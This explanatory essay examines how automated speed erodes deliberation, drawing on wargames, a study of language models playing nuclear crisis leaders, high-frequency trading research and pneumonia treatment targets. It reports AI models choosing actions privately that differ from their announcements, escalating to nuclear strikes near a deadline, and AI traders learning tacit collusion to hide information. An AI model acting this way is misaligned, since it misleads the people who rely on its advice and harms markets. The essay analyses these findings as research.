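Researchers cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with half the time to deliberate, so they use simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by the American research organisation RAND, included a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons. In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. According to the report, machines are also likely to be worse than people at understanding the signals that countries send one another in a crisis, especially signals that they want to de-escalate.

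Players in the game chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and sometimes used that choice to signal resolve. This resembles mobilisation in 1914. A government that lets its weapons respond automatically makes its threat more believable, because the enemy can see that it has less chance to back down. But it also gives up the time it would need to reconsider if the threat fails. Leaders may therefore give up time to deliberate as a bargaining move, even if no one is overloaded with lower-level decisions.

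RAND's finding is more useful as an illustration of how this could happen than as an estimate of how often it would. A single exploratory game cannot show how the same players would have behaved with slower machines, and this one predates the language models that governments now use. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a better design for identifying causes. In early 2023, it ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. The same method could vary response time, for example by giving some groups an hour and others a day.

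### Language models with and without a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders on both sides of a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and the side that acted more aggressively usually gained territory.

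The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. Zero meant returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 100 meant all-out conventional war, 450 meant a first limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 meant a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Small random accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear action further up the scale than the model had chosen.

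Nine games had no deadline apart from a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline known in advance: play would stop after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whichever model then held more territory would win. The table's win counts exclude games between two copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
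|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back even as it lost ground, and it used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, compared with every game when there was a deadline. Opponents that had come to expect restraint were unprepared, and two of the deadline games ended in a knockout nuclear strike on the final turn. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Claude's results got worse mainly because it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2, whereas it had won all three without a deadline.

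In one game over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, the last. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", and it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A last turn can make a strike more attractive because waiting no longer offers a chance to recover. Suppose a player values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a nuclear catastrophe at −20. A strike with a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of catastrophe is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If waiting leaves a 30% chance of recovering and winning, it is worth 3, so the player should wait. On the last turn, waiting is worth 0, so the player should strike.

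The player in this example thinks just as carefully both times. As far as the design shows, the models did too, since they went through the same three stages of reasoning on every turn in both kinds of game. Payne's deadlines changed the consequences of waiting but did not reduce the time a model had to think. The results therefore apply better to ultimatums, which penalize delay, than to headquarters where leaders are too busy to reflect.

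The deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the leader's regime faced destruction. Such stakes might lead a model to escalate however many turns were left. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario that allowed fifteen. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. But he reports that GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, which is better evidence that the deadline mattered.

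The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against other models, eight of them with a deadline, and all six of its wins came in those eight. If the deadline had made no difference, this would still happen about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but GPT-5.2 stands out because it changed the most of the three models, and the chance that at least one of three would show such a pattern is higher than 3%.

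More turns did not make the models more willing to compromise. In 21 games, none of them chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne finds this alarming. Unlike the models, Kennedy made a concession in 1962, when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But Payne's game rewarded territory and had no action for such a trade. Because the models could only choose from a fixed list of actions, and could not add new options as Thompson and Stevenson tried to do, the simulation is a poor test of reframing, however long it lasts.

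These results are weak evidence of how presidents would behave, because the models had no lives or families at risk. Newer models have also replaced all three. The results are more relevant to leaders who ask AI for advice. If a model recommends patience on Monday and a strike on Friday, its user should want to know whether the facts have changed or only the wording of the deadline. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios could easily have mistaken it for a reliably cautious adviser.

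### When officers say they would trust AI

How much AI shortens the time people have to deliberate in a real crisis will depend partly on how much officers trust it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology used in a large war against a powerful enemy, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose and precision, how independently it operated, who regulated it, and how many civilians died and soldiers survived.

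Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest death toll reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 over no regulation. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with some human control. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference. This is mildly reassuring, because fear of falling behind a rival did great damage in 1914.

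Lushenko argues that officers do not simply defer to machines, and their answers suggest they would want people to keep some control over strategic decisions. But speed was not among the nine features, so the survey cannot show how much human control officers would give up for a faster response. The scenario also described a technology used in a war already under way, although he thinks the same attitudes apply when leaders deliberate about strategy. He acknowledges that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The Patriot crews of 2003 might well have said in a survey that they would never trust a machine over human reports that contradicted it.

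## High-frequency trading and the research behind share prices

An investor who studies companies has more time than Kennedy's advisers had in 1962. She can spend a month on one firm, but she will do so only while the research is profitable. Fast trading could harm her research by taking the profit from it, even if she has as much time as before. Share markets are a good place to look for this effect because exchanges record every order and American regulators once slowed trading in some randomly chosen shares.

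Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to place and manage orders automatically. High-frequency trading is its fastest form. The programs react within fractions of a second, hold shares briefly and keep few of them overnight. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2019) puts it at about half of share trading in America and a third in Europe. High-frequency trading firms keep their computers in or near the exchange's data centre to shorten the distance their messages travel. Some firms make markets by offering to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earning the difference, called the spread. Others look for signs that a price is about to move and trade before it does.

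*Speed Acquisition*, a theoretical paper on why investors pay for speed, describes two steps by which information gets into prices. Investors first discover the information, and then their trading moves the price. Suppose a retailer's sales are falling. An analyst who visits forty of its shops in March sees empty aisles and sells her shares, which pushes the price down. In May the company publishes its results, and a program reads them and sells within milliseconds. The program is very good at the second step, but only the analyst did the first. If nobody visits the shops, the price will stay too high all through April and then fall very quickly in May.

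Placing or cancelling one order is a lower-level decision. The higher-level judgement is about which companies deserve more money and what each company should build with it. Research into companies is an input to that judgement, so a loss of research matters here only if the resulting decisions get worse.

### How a fast trader can make research unprofitable

Suppose a fund spends $300,000 studying a company whose shares cost $10, and correctly concludes that they are worth $11. It wants to buy 500,000 of them. One huge order would drive the price up, so the fund spreads small orders through the day. Its buying still raises the price somewhat, and it pays $10.20 on average. Suppose instead that a fast trader recognises the pattern after the first 100,000 shares and buys before the fund can buy the rest.

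| | Fund goes undetected | Fast trader detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the first 100,000 shares | $10.10 | $10.10 |
| Average price of the other 400,000 | $10.225 | $10.60 |
| Gain when the price reaches $11 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of the research | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit or loss | $100,000 profit | $50,000 loss |

The fund lost money even though it was right about the company, while the fast trader made money knowing only that someone was buying the shares. If the fund expects this to happen again, it will not study the next company, and that company's shares will stay at the wrong price until the company publishes its results. Fast traders do not have to take much to cause this. In the example, the fund's profit disappears once its average purchase price rises by 20 cents, or 2%.

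*The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021) explains how programs detect such orders. A fund with a lot to buy often has to start first thing in the morning, and programs recognise the early purchases and buy the same shares, expecting more orders to follow. Charles Lee, a Stanford accounting professor, compares the programs to "gnats on an elephant". *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading* (Yan, 2019) retells a scene from Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* in which a trader saw 100,000 shares on offer at $4 across four exchanges. When he pressed the button to buy them all, the offers vanished and the price rose.

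Such stories do not show how much large investors lose overall. Gider and colleagues cite studies of the Swedish and Canadian markets in which fast traders apparently spotted large institutional orders and made them more expensive to complete. But they also cite a British study that found no significant effect of high-frequency trading on institutions' costs.

Funds can also defend themselves. In a model by Yang and Zhu, which Gider and colleagues summarise, an informed investor adds random trades to hide her intentions. This protects some of her profit, but her trades then reveal less about the company, and she does less research to begin with. Fast traders who follow other people's orders also cannot end all research, because they would have nobody left to follow.

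Fast trading can even make research more profitable. If competition among fast market makers narrows the spread, the fund pays less to trade. Saving five cents a share on 500,000 shares is worth $25,000, enough to pay for many shop visits. The average researcher gains from cheaper trading but loses to detection, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

How fast traders act may matter less than how much faster some are than others. In *Price formation in markets with trading delays*, Pinter and Üslü use a model to show that if informed and uninformed traders face the same delay, the length of the delay doesn't affect how well prices combine what people know. This is similar to Boyd's idea of tempo, in which an army's speed matters relative to its enemy's.

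### Price jumps at earnings announcements

Economists cannot observe investors' research directly, but they can measure it by how share prices move around companies' scheduled quarterly earnings announcements. Whatever investors had already worked out is in the price beforehand, and the rest shows up as a jump when the earnings are announced. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, applied this idea to 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares over one quarter.

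His measure, the price jump ratio, divides the price movement around the announcement by the total movement over the announcement and the month before it. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) gives the exact windows: the announcement runs from one trading day before the news to two days after it, and the total starts 21 trading days before the news. If a share rises by 10% over the whole period and four of those ten points come at the announcement, the ratio is 0.4, and investors had anticipated 60% of the news. A higher ratio means they had anticipated less. A single ratio can be meaningless, since a share that rises five points before the announcement and falls four during it has a ratio of −4, so the measure is useful only across many announcements.

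Exchanges do not label orders as human or automatic, so Weller looked for four signs that tend to indicate automated trading: trades of fewer than 100 shares, a small average trade size, many orders per trade and many cancellations per trade. These signs are rough, since a person can also sell 60 shares.

Comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading would not show that programs reduce research, because programs may favour shares that few people study anyway. Weller's solution relies on a rule that American share prices move in steps of at least one cent. Suppose two companies each become 0.05% more valuable. For a share priced at $100, that is five cents, and programs will update their orders. For a share priced at $5, it is a quarter of a cent, which is too small a change for the price to reflect. Algorithmic trading is therefore more active in high-priced shares. But a share's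 price in dollars is fairly arbitrary, since a company can split each $100 share into twenty $5 shares without changing its business. This let Weller use the price level to identify differences in algorithmic trading that had little to do with the company.

He found that prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, which is roughly the difference between a share with an average amount of it and one with a lot. The loss was visible up to a month before the announcement.

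The weak point is the assumption that price levels are arbitrary. Shares often become cheap because the company has done badly, and analysts may lose interest in it. This would work against Weller's result, since it would mean less research on cheap shares, while he found less information in expensive ones. But other differences between cheap and expensive shares could favour his result, and nobody can rule them all out.

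The harm he measured also seems to have modest consequences. The missing information becomes public within a month, and a price that is wrong for three weeks should not have much influence on the decision to build a factory that takes three years to complete.

Gider and colleagues studied how well share prices in 18 stock markets predicted companies' cash flows one to five years later. High-frequency trading started at different times, from 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India, and in a few markets it barely started. Hong Kong and South Korea taxed every trade, and mainland China did not let investors buy and sell the same share on the same day. The researchers could therefore compare markets where fast trading had begun with markets where it had not.

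After high-frequency trading began, share prices predicted companies' cash flows less well. Their predictive power fell by at least 48% of a standard deviation for horizons of two years or more, and by about 88% for five years. Mutual funds' holdings also became more like the market as a whole, as one would expect if managers were doing less research of their own.

These estimates are striking but not fully reliable, because they come from only eighteen markets and exchanges did not adopt fast trading at random. The researchers inferred when it began in each market from sudden rises in cancelled orders and falls in trade size. The same period included a financial crisis and a boom in index-tracking funds, which would also make holdings more alike. Gider and colleagues tested whether the growth of exchange-traded index funds explained their results and concluded that it did not, but something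 else that spread from country to country in the same order could still explain them.

### Rough information that arrives first

Fast traders can also undercut researchers without detecting their orders. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) models a market with two kinds of information. A raw signal, such as a program's instant reading of a news report, arrives early and is either right or pure noise. A processed signal arrives later, after someone has determined whether the raw signal was right.

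In a simplified example, a raw signal indicates that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and such signals are right 70% of the time. If nobody trades on the raw signal, an analyst who checks it earns $10 a share when it is right and nothing when it is noise, or $7 on average. If fast traders act first, they push the price up by $7, the signal's average value. The analyst then earns only $3 when the signal is right, and $7 when it is noise, by selling the overpriced share. Her average falls to $4.20, so some analysts will stop checking.

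The effect reverses if the raw signal is bad enough. If the signal is right only 30% of the time, the analyst would earn $3 on average without fast traders but $4.20 with them, because they make so many mistakes for her to correct. In Dugast and Foucault's full model, where the people who sell information also adjust their fees, cheaper raw signals increase demand for careful analysis only if the raw signal is right less than half the time. Otherwise, cheaper raw signals make prices more informative in the short run but can make them less informative in the long run.

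In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index dropped at once and recovered in less than three minutes. Errors like this make the news, but people who check the facts can profit from them. A fast signal that is usually right is more worrying in the model, because it leaves so little profit for anyone who looks for the exceptions.

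This result comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. In a later model, presented in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), investors search through growing amounts of data for good predictors, and the abundance of data makes prices more informative. The models differ because cheaper data can give investors either a quicker rough answer, as in the first, or a better chance of finding a good one, as in the second.

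### The tick-size pilot

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designed for another purpose. Congress worried that too few traders were making markets in small companies' shares. For two years from October 2016, the SEC set the minimum price step, or tick, at five cents instead of one for about 1,200 randomly chosen companies worth up to $3 billion each. About 1,400 similar companies kept the one-cent tick.

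A wider tick reduces the advantage of trading programs. To get ahead of someone offering $10.00 for a share, a program had to offer $10.05 instead of $10.01. Prices also changed less often, so there was less to gain from reacting quickly. Lee and Watts found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11%, measured by the same four traces that Weller used.

Lee and Watts also found that, in the companies with wider ticks, price movements in the three months before an earnings announcement became a better guide to whether earnings would beat expectations. Prices also moved less in step with the market as a whole, which suggests that investors were trading more on news about the particular company. When the earnings came out, the price reaction was about 7% smaller. It seems more likely that investors already knew part of the news than that the market had become slower to react, because Lee and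 Watts found no sign that prices took longer to settle afterwards.

Direct evidence of research was weaker. Views of the companies' official filings on the SEC's website before announcements rose by only 1% to 4%, so Andrews overstates the change when he writes that these searches "surged". Investors have many other sources, though, so these views may capture only part of the change in research. Weller's jump ratio fell by 4% to 5%, as he would predict, but the result was only marginally significant.

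Because the SEC chose the companies at random, the wider tick almost certainly caused these differences, but it is less certain that it did so by slowing algorithms. Lee and Watts cite evidence that the wider tick also made trading cheaper for large institutions and more expensive for small investors. Cheaper trading gives institutions a reason to do more research even if programs never detected their orders. As in the trial of AI assistants in offices, where the tool did more than save time, random assignment can't show which effect of the change was responsible.

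The experiment was also costly. Spreads widened by about 0.24% of the share price, and trading volume fell by about 18%. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) found that among affected shares that had previously had small spreads, prices fell by between 1.75% and 3.2%. For those companies, a share price that better reflects their prospects may not make up for the loss. The experiment covered only small companies, so it is unclear whether giant companies, with many more analysts and traders, would respond in the same way.

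### From share prices to factories

Company managers know more than outsiders about their costs and products, but investors collectively may know more about demand, competitors and the economy. Suppose a manufacturer announces plans for a new factory and its share price drops. Its managers may conclude that investors have seen something they missed, and reconsider the plan. If fast trading makes share prices reflect less research, it might affect higher-level judgement by depriving managers of this outside opinion on the company's direction.

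The legal scholar Yesha Yadav argued early on, in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), that algorithmic trading makes prices a poorer guide to where capital should go. Yan tested a version of this argument by measuring how closely companies' investment followed their market value relative to their assets. He found that investment responded less to share prices in companies with more algorithmic trading. The effect was stronger in companies that few analysts followed and in shares that were hard to trade. Financial analysts also drew less on share prices when revising their forecasts for companies with more algorithmic trading.

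Yan also found that companies performed worse in the one or two years after heavy algorithmic trading, with lower returns on assets and slower sales growth. This is his most important result and his least secure, because it is an association, and programs may trade heavily in companies that are about to struggle for other reasons. For his main result he used Weller's method, which treats the share price level as a source of arbitrary variation. This is harder to defend here than in Weller's study, because the share price also helps determine the market value that managers are supposed to be responding to.

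*The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, by Ye, Zheng and Zhu, avoided this problem by using the tick-size pilot. In companies with the wider tick, investment became 58% more responsive to share prices than before. Its response to cash flow, which managers can see without looking at the market, did not change. Managers who had published investment forecasts also revised them more in line with the market's reaction. The effect was concentrated in companies where algorithmic trading had fallen most.

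Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from companies outside the pilot, which began to respond more to the share prices of competitors with the wider tick and less to the share prices of competitors in the comparison group. A wider tick might have changed a company's own investment by making it easier to raise money, but it is hard to see how that would make other companies pay more attention to its share price.

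The size of the result is a reason for caution, though. An 11% drop in algorithmic trading accompanied a 58% rise in how strongly investment responded to prices. Either research is very sensitive to small changes in algorithmic trading, or the wider tick also affected investment's response to prices in other ways, or the estimate is imprecise. Ye and colleagues warn against applying the result to large firms, because small firms know less about their markets and have more to learn from prices.

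It is also uncertain how much of this response is learning. If managers and investors both know that demand is rising, the share price and investment will rise together even if neither side has learned from the other. The economist Han Zhang estimates that 54% of the link between investment and prices in American companies comes from information managers already had, and 46% from what they learned in the market. A stronger link therefore may not mean more learning. More learning may not improve decisions either, because managers can draw the wrong lesson from a burst of investor enthusiasm.

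### Evidence that fast trading helps

Many studies find that algorithms improve markets. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange replaced manual updates of its best prices with an automatic system called Autoquote. The staged rollout let researchers compare shares that had the system with shares that were still waiting for it. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that spreads narrowed under Autoquote, especially for large companies. This made shares cheaper to buy and sell, which directly benefits pension savers. Yan cites other work in which fast traders bought when prices were temporarily too low and sold when they were temporarily too high, pushing prices towards their lasting values.

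Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, ran a cleaner test in a laboratory. Volunteers traded an asset whose value became clearer when the experimenters announced some news. In some markets, a program replaced one large trader. With either of the two programs tested, prices followed the asset's true value more closely and fluctuated less. Markets with only human traders achieved 35% of the possible gains from trade. Markets with a program that posted offers for others to accept achieved 60%, but the program took nearly all of the extra gain. The other program, which quickly accepted outdated offers after the news, did not significantly raise the total gains and left human traders worse off.

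These studies mostly concern how well prices absorb information that already exists. In the laboratory, the experimenters gave traders the news, so no trader could be discouraged from looking for it. Weller's findings and those of Corgnet and colleagues can both be right, because a price can react perfectly to every announcement and still reflect little unannounced information.

Some evidence conflicts with Yan's more directly. Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic trading and investment-to-price sensitivity*, found that algorithmic trading as a whole made companies' investment respond more to share prices and improved companies' performance. In *The good and evil of algos* (2025), they found that programs that post offers for others to accept encouraged research and helped managers learn from prices, while programs that accept other people's offers discouraged research, and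 companies' performance deteriorated.

This is a plausible way to reconcile the studies, and it matches the worked example, in which cheaper trading helps the fund and being detected hurts it. The studies may also conflict partly because they cover different periods. Aliyev and colleagues relied on the introduction of Autoquote in 2003, when algorithmic trading was new, while Yan's data begin in 2012. Programs may have done more good when they replaced slow clerks than when they competed to be microseconds faster than one another.

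Long-run trends in share prices do not settle whether fast trading drives out research. *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?* reports that the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have become better at predicting earnings, while those of the average public company have become worse. The decline would be consistent with fast trading reducing research, but the paper explains it through investors' choices about which companies to gather data on. It attributes most of the improvement in the index to its companies becoming older and larger. Both trends also go back to the 1960s, long before high-frequency trading.

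### The Flash Crash

The best-known failure of fast trading happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. During a large automated sale of stock-index futures, fast traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves while other buyers withdrew. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. Many lower-level decisions had gone wrong together, but nobody's view of what the companies were worth had changed, and investors could see the mistake immediately. A loss of research gives investors no such warning, because a price that nobody has investigated looks like any other. Lee and Watts note that the SEC responded to the crash by building the database of orders and cancellations that they, Weller and Yan later used to study that problem.

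### Trading with AI

Most of this evidence is about programs that follow fixed rules, but newer programs learn. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI (2026)* describes a simulation by Dou and colleagues in which several AI traders each received private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how to profit from it. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, they learned to trade on it less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept the price from revealing what they knew and left more profit for all of them. Prices became less informative and the asset became harder to trade. Weller also measured how informative prices are, but speed is not the cause of the harm here, since AI traders could learn the same restraint while making one trade a day.

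AI traders also have trouble combining what they know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents (2026)* reports an experiment in which AI agents traded in a prediction market, where prices are meant to pool the traders' information. As the environment became more complex, the agents struggled to reason about one another, and prices became less accurate. It is not known how far such results apply to real exchanges. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance (2026)* finds that most evidence on how AI agents affect markets comes from simulations, and that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

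Huang and You (2026) studied real mutual funds, which are among the investors expected to do slow research. They link the funds' adoption of AI to short-termism, as investors shifted their attention between time horizons, and report effects on prices and companies' investment. The funds' own new tools may be better suited to questions with quick answers, which is a different problem from losing profit to a faster rival.

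AI could also make research profitable again by lowering its cost. If it cut the cost of studying the company in the worked example from $300,000 to $30,000, the fund would make $220,000 even with a fast trader following it. More companies would then be worth studying, including small ones that analysts now ignore. But rivals could buy the same analysis. Once many funds act on it within minutes, it becomes the early signal in Dugast and Foucault's model, and any research the AI did not do becomes the slower work that the model compares with that signal.

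In the simplified model, the better that signal gets, the less an analyst earns by checking it. If it is right 90% of the time, fast traders push the price up by $9, and an analyst who checks earns an average of $1.80 a share instead of the $9 she would have earned before. Prices would usually be more accurate than today's. But one time in ten the share would be $9 too expensive, and hardly anyone would have a reason to check.

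## Clinical decision support and the time to reconsider a diagnosis

Doctors have a stronger reason than investors to check an answer that is usually right, because a patient may die when it is wrong. Many doctors now use clinical decision support, software that helps them choose the next step in a patient's care. Some of it issues alerts, for instance when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Order sets bundle the usual tests and treatments for a condition so that a doctor can order them together. Triage software ranks patients or scans by urgency, and diagnostic tools, which increasingly use language models, suggest possible diagnoses.

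The lower-level decision is which test or treatment to order next, and the higher-level one is whether the working diagnosis, the illness the doctor currently believes the patient has, is right. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department coughing and short of breath. The doctor suspects pneumonia and orders an X-ray, antibiotics and a bed. Each order is sensible for pneumonia, but if the man has heart failure, the doctor chose them all for the wrong illness.

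Premature closure means that a clinician stops considering other diagnoses before the evidence justifies it. In diagnostic momentum, a diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next, although nobody has added evidence. For example, an emergency doctor writes "probable pneumonia", the ward doctor copies down "pneumonia", and by the third day no one remembers that the diagnosis was uncertain. The reviewers who approved the Belgrade embassy as a target made much the same mistake, each relying on the previous review.

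### Antibiotics within four hours

Some of the best evidence on haste and diagnosis comes from a speed rule that predates modern AI. In 2004, American hospitals began to publish the share of their pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival, down from an earlier goal of eight hours. *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes the main evidence for the change, a study of nearly 14,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Those treated within four hours were less likely to die, but O'Reilly (2008) points out in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* that nobody had tested earlier treatment in a randomised trial.

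Supporters were responding to real delays. Mark Metersky, a lung specialist who advised Medicare's pneumonia project, told O'Reilly that too many patients had waited six, eight or ten hours for a first dose, and that some died because of it. But the patients who wait longest may differ from the rest. In a study of 451 patients summarised by the AAFP, the American family doctors' association, those who waited more than four hours were more often old, confused or without a fever. Such patients are harder to diagnose, and age and confusion also make pneumonia more dangerous. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from earlier treatment.

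The score also covered only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so treating early could never hurt it, however many patients got antibiotics they didn't need. A doctor might still be unsure about a patient after three and a half hours. If she gives him antibiotics and he has pneumonia, the hospital's score improves. If he turns out to have heart failure, he is left out of the calculation. If she waits for another test and he does have pneumonia, the score gets worse.

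*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared patients whom emergency doctors at a Baltimore hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia before and after the change. The share who met standard criteria for the disease at admission fell from 45.9% to 33.8%. By discharge, when more test results were in, the share was 62.0% before the change and 53.9% after, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) found a steeper fall at another hospital, St. John, where pneumonia was the final diagnosis for 75.9% of such patients in the first half of 2003 and 58.9% in the first half of 2005.

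Converting these percentages into patients makes it easier to see what happened.

| Hospital and period | Admitted with pneumonia | Confirmed by discharge | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, eight-hour target | 255 | 158 | 97 |
| Baltimore, four-hour target | 293 | 158 | 135 |
| St. John, 2003 | 199 | 151 | 48 |
| St. John, 2005 | 319 | 188 | 131 |

In Baltimore, doctors gave the diagnosis to 38 more people, but the number of confirmed cases stayed the same. At St. John they gave it to 120 more, and confirmed cases rose by only 37. Neither hospital had a comparison group, so some of this could reflect a different mix of patients from year to year. But it looks as if doctors had started giving the diagnosis to people they would previously have investigated further.

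A wrong diagnosis can harm patients in several ways. O'Reilly reports that delays in reaching the correct diagnosis rose by 23% in Baltimore, and that another study linked overuse of antibiotics under the target to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at a small rural hospital. HCPLive, covering earlier research by Metersky, adds that antibiotics can mask the underlying condition, making the error harder to discover. Deaths at St. John did not change significantly.

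In the Baltimore result, the share of patients who failed to meet the criteria rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, or by a little over a fifth. Press coverage made this sound worse. O'Reilly writes that doctors became 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients, but 39% is the fall in the odds of meeting the criteria.

Speed itself may not have made diagnosis less accurate in Baltimore, where the average time to a first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158. Both averages were well under four hours. The pressure probably affected the puzzling patients, who would have benefited most from another hour of tests. Doctors seem to have worked toward the measured target instead of its purpose, more than they ran out of time. At St. John, however, the share of patients treated within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%.

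### The national figures and the end of the rule

Dale Bratzler, who had helped produce the research behind the target, objected that evidence from one hospital could not show a systematic problem. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) gave him some support, using national data on 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant.

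However, the survey did not record whether the diagnoses were correct, and it could easily have missed a change as large as Baltimore's 15% rise in pneumonia admissions. The same rise would take a national rate of 10% to 11.5%, which is hard to tell apart from the 11% in the survey.

The paper found that patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor at the highest-scoring hospitals and 66 minutes at the lowest-scoring ones. The gap was about the same for other patients. The faster hospitals seem to have cut time in the waiting room, when no one was thinking about the patient. But waiting times, diagnosis rates and antibiotic use together explained only 4% of the variation in scores, so hospitals must have differed in other ways too.

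Officials loosened the rule in stages. From 2005, hospitals could leave out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008) reports that the National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, extended the limit from four hours to six in April 2007 because of "unintended consequences". The four-hour version remained in force until the end of 2008 because Medicare had tied it to hospital payments and needed a formal rule to retire it. In the Federal Register (2011), the agency proposed dropping the six-hour version too, because it might encourage inappropriate antibiotic use. Foley's *Medicare Program Final Rule for Acute Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Policies* confirms that the agency dropped it.

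The exemption for uncertain cases addressed the problem more directly than the two extra hours did. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) reports the criticism that the rule pressured doctors to treat patients before they knew what was wrong. An exemption lets a doctor write "not sure yet" without hurting the hospital's score. It also lets hospitals hide slow care by labeling a neglected patient's diagnosis as uncertain.

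### Alerts that doctors stop reading

Drug safety alerts are designed to interrupt doctors as they prescribe, to give them a chance to reconsider. The review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

Many overrides are correct, for example when a patient has taken the two drugs together for years with regular blood tests. The danger is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are irrelevant. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a day and two of them matter. Reading each properly takes 30 seconds, so reading them all would take 50 minutes. If she dismisses 90 unread and the important ones look like the rest, she will miss 1.8 of the two on average. Her choice may still be reasonable given how little each alert is worth, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's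 model of a reviewer with a growing queue.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Patients who set off many reminders also tend to be sicker and take up more of the visit, which could explain part of the drop.

Making an alert harder to dismiss can make doctors more likely to heed it, but it can also delay urgent treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that all but blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Doctors abandoned the combination 57% of the time, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed urgently.

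Drug alerts also seldom test the diagnosis. They mostly check a prescription against the patient's other drugs and allergies. A doctor could respond correctly to all 100 alerts and still be treating the wrong illness, with 50 minutes less to notice. It is plausible that losing this time makes a wrong diagnosis harder to catch, but override rates cannot establish that because they cover prescriptions and don't record whether anyone reconsidered the diagnosis.

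### Right and wrong advice from AI

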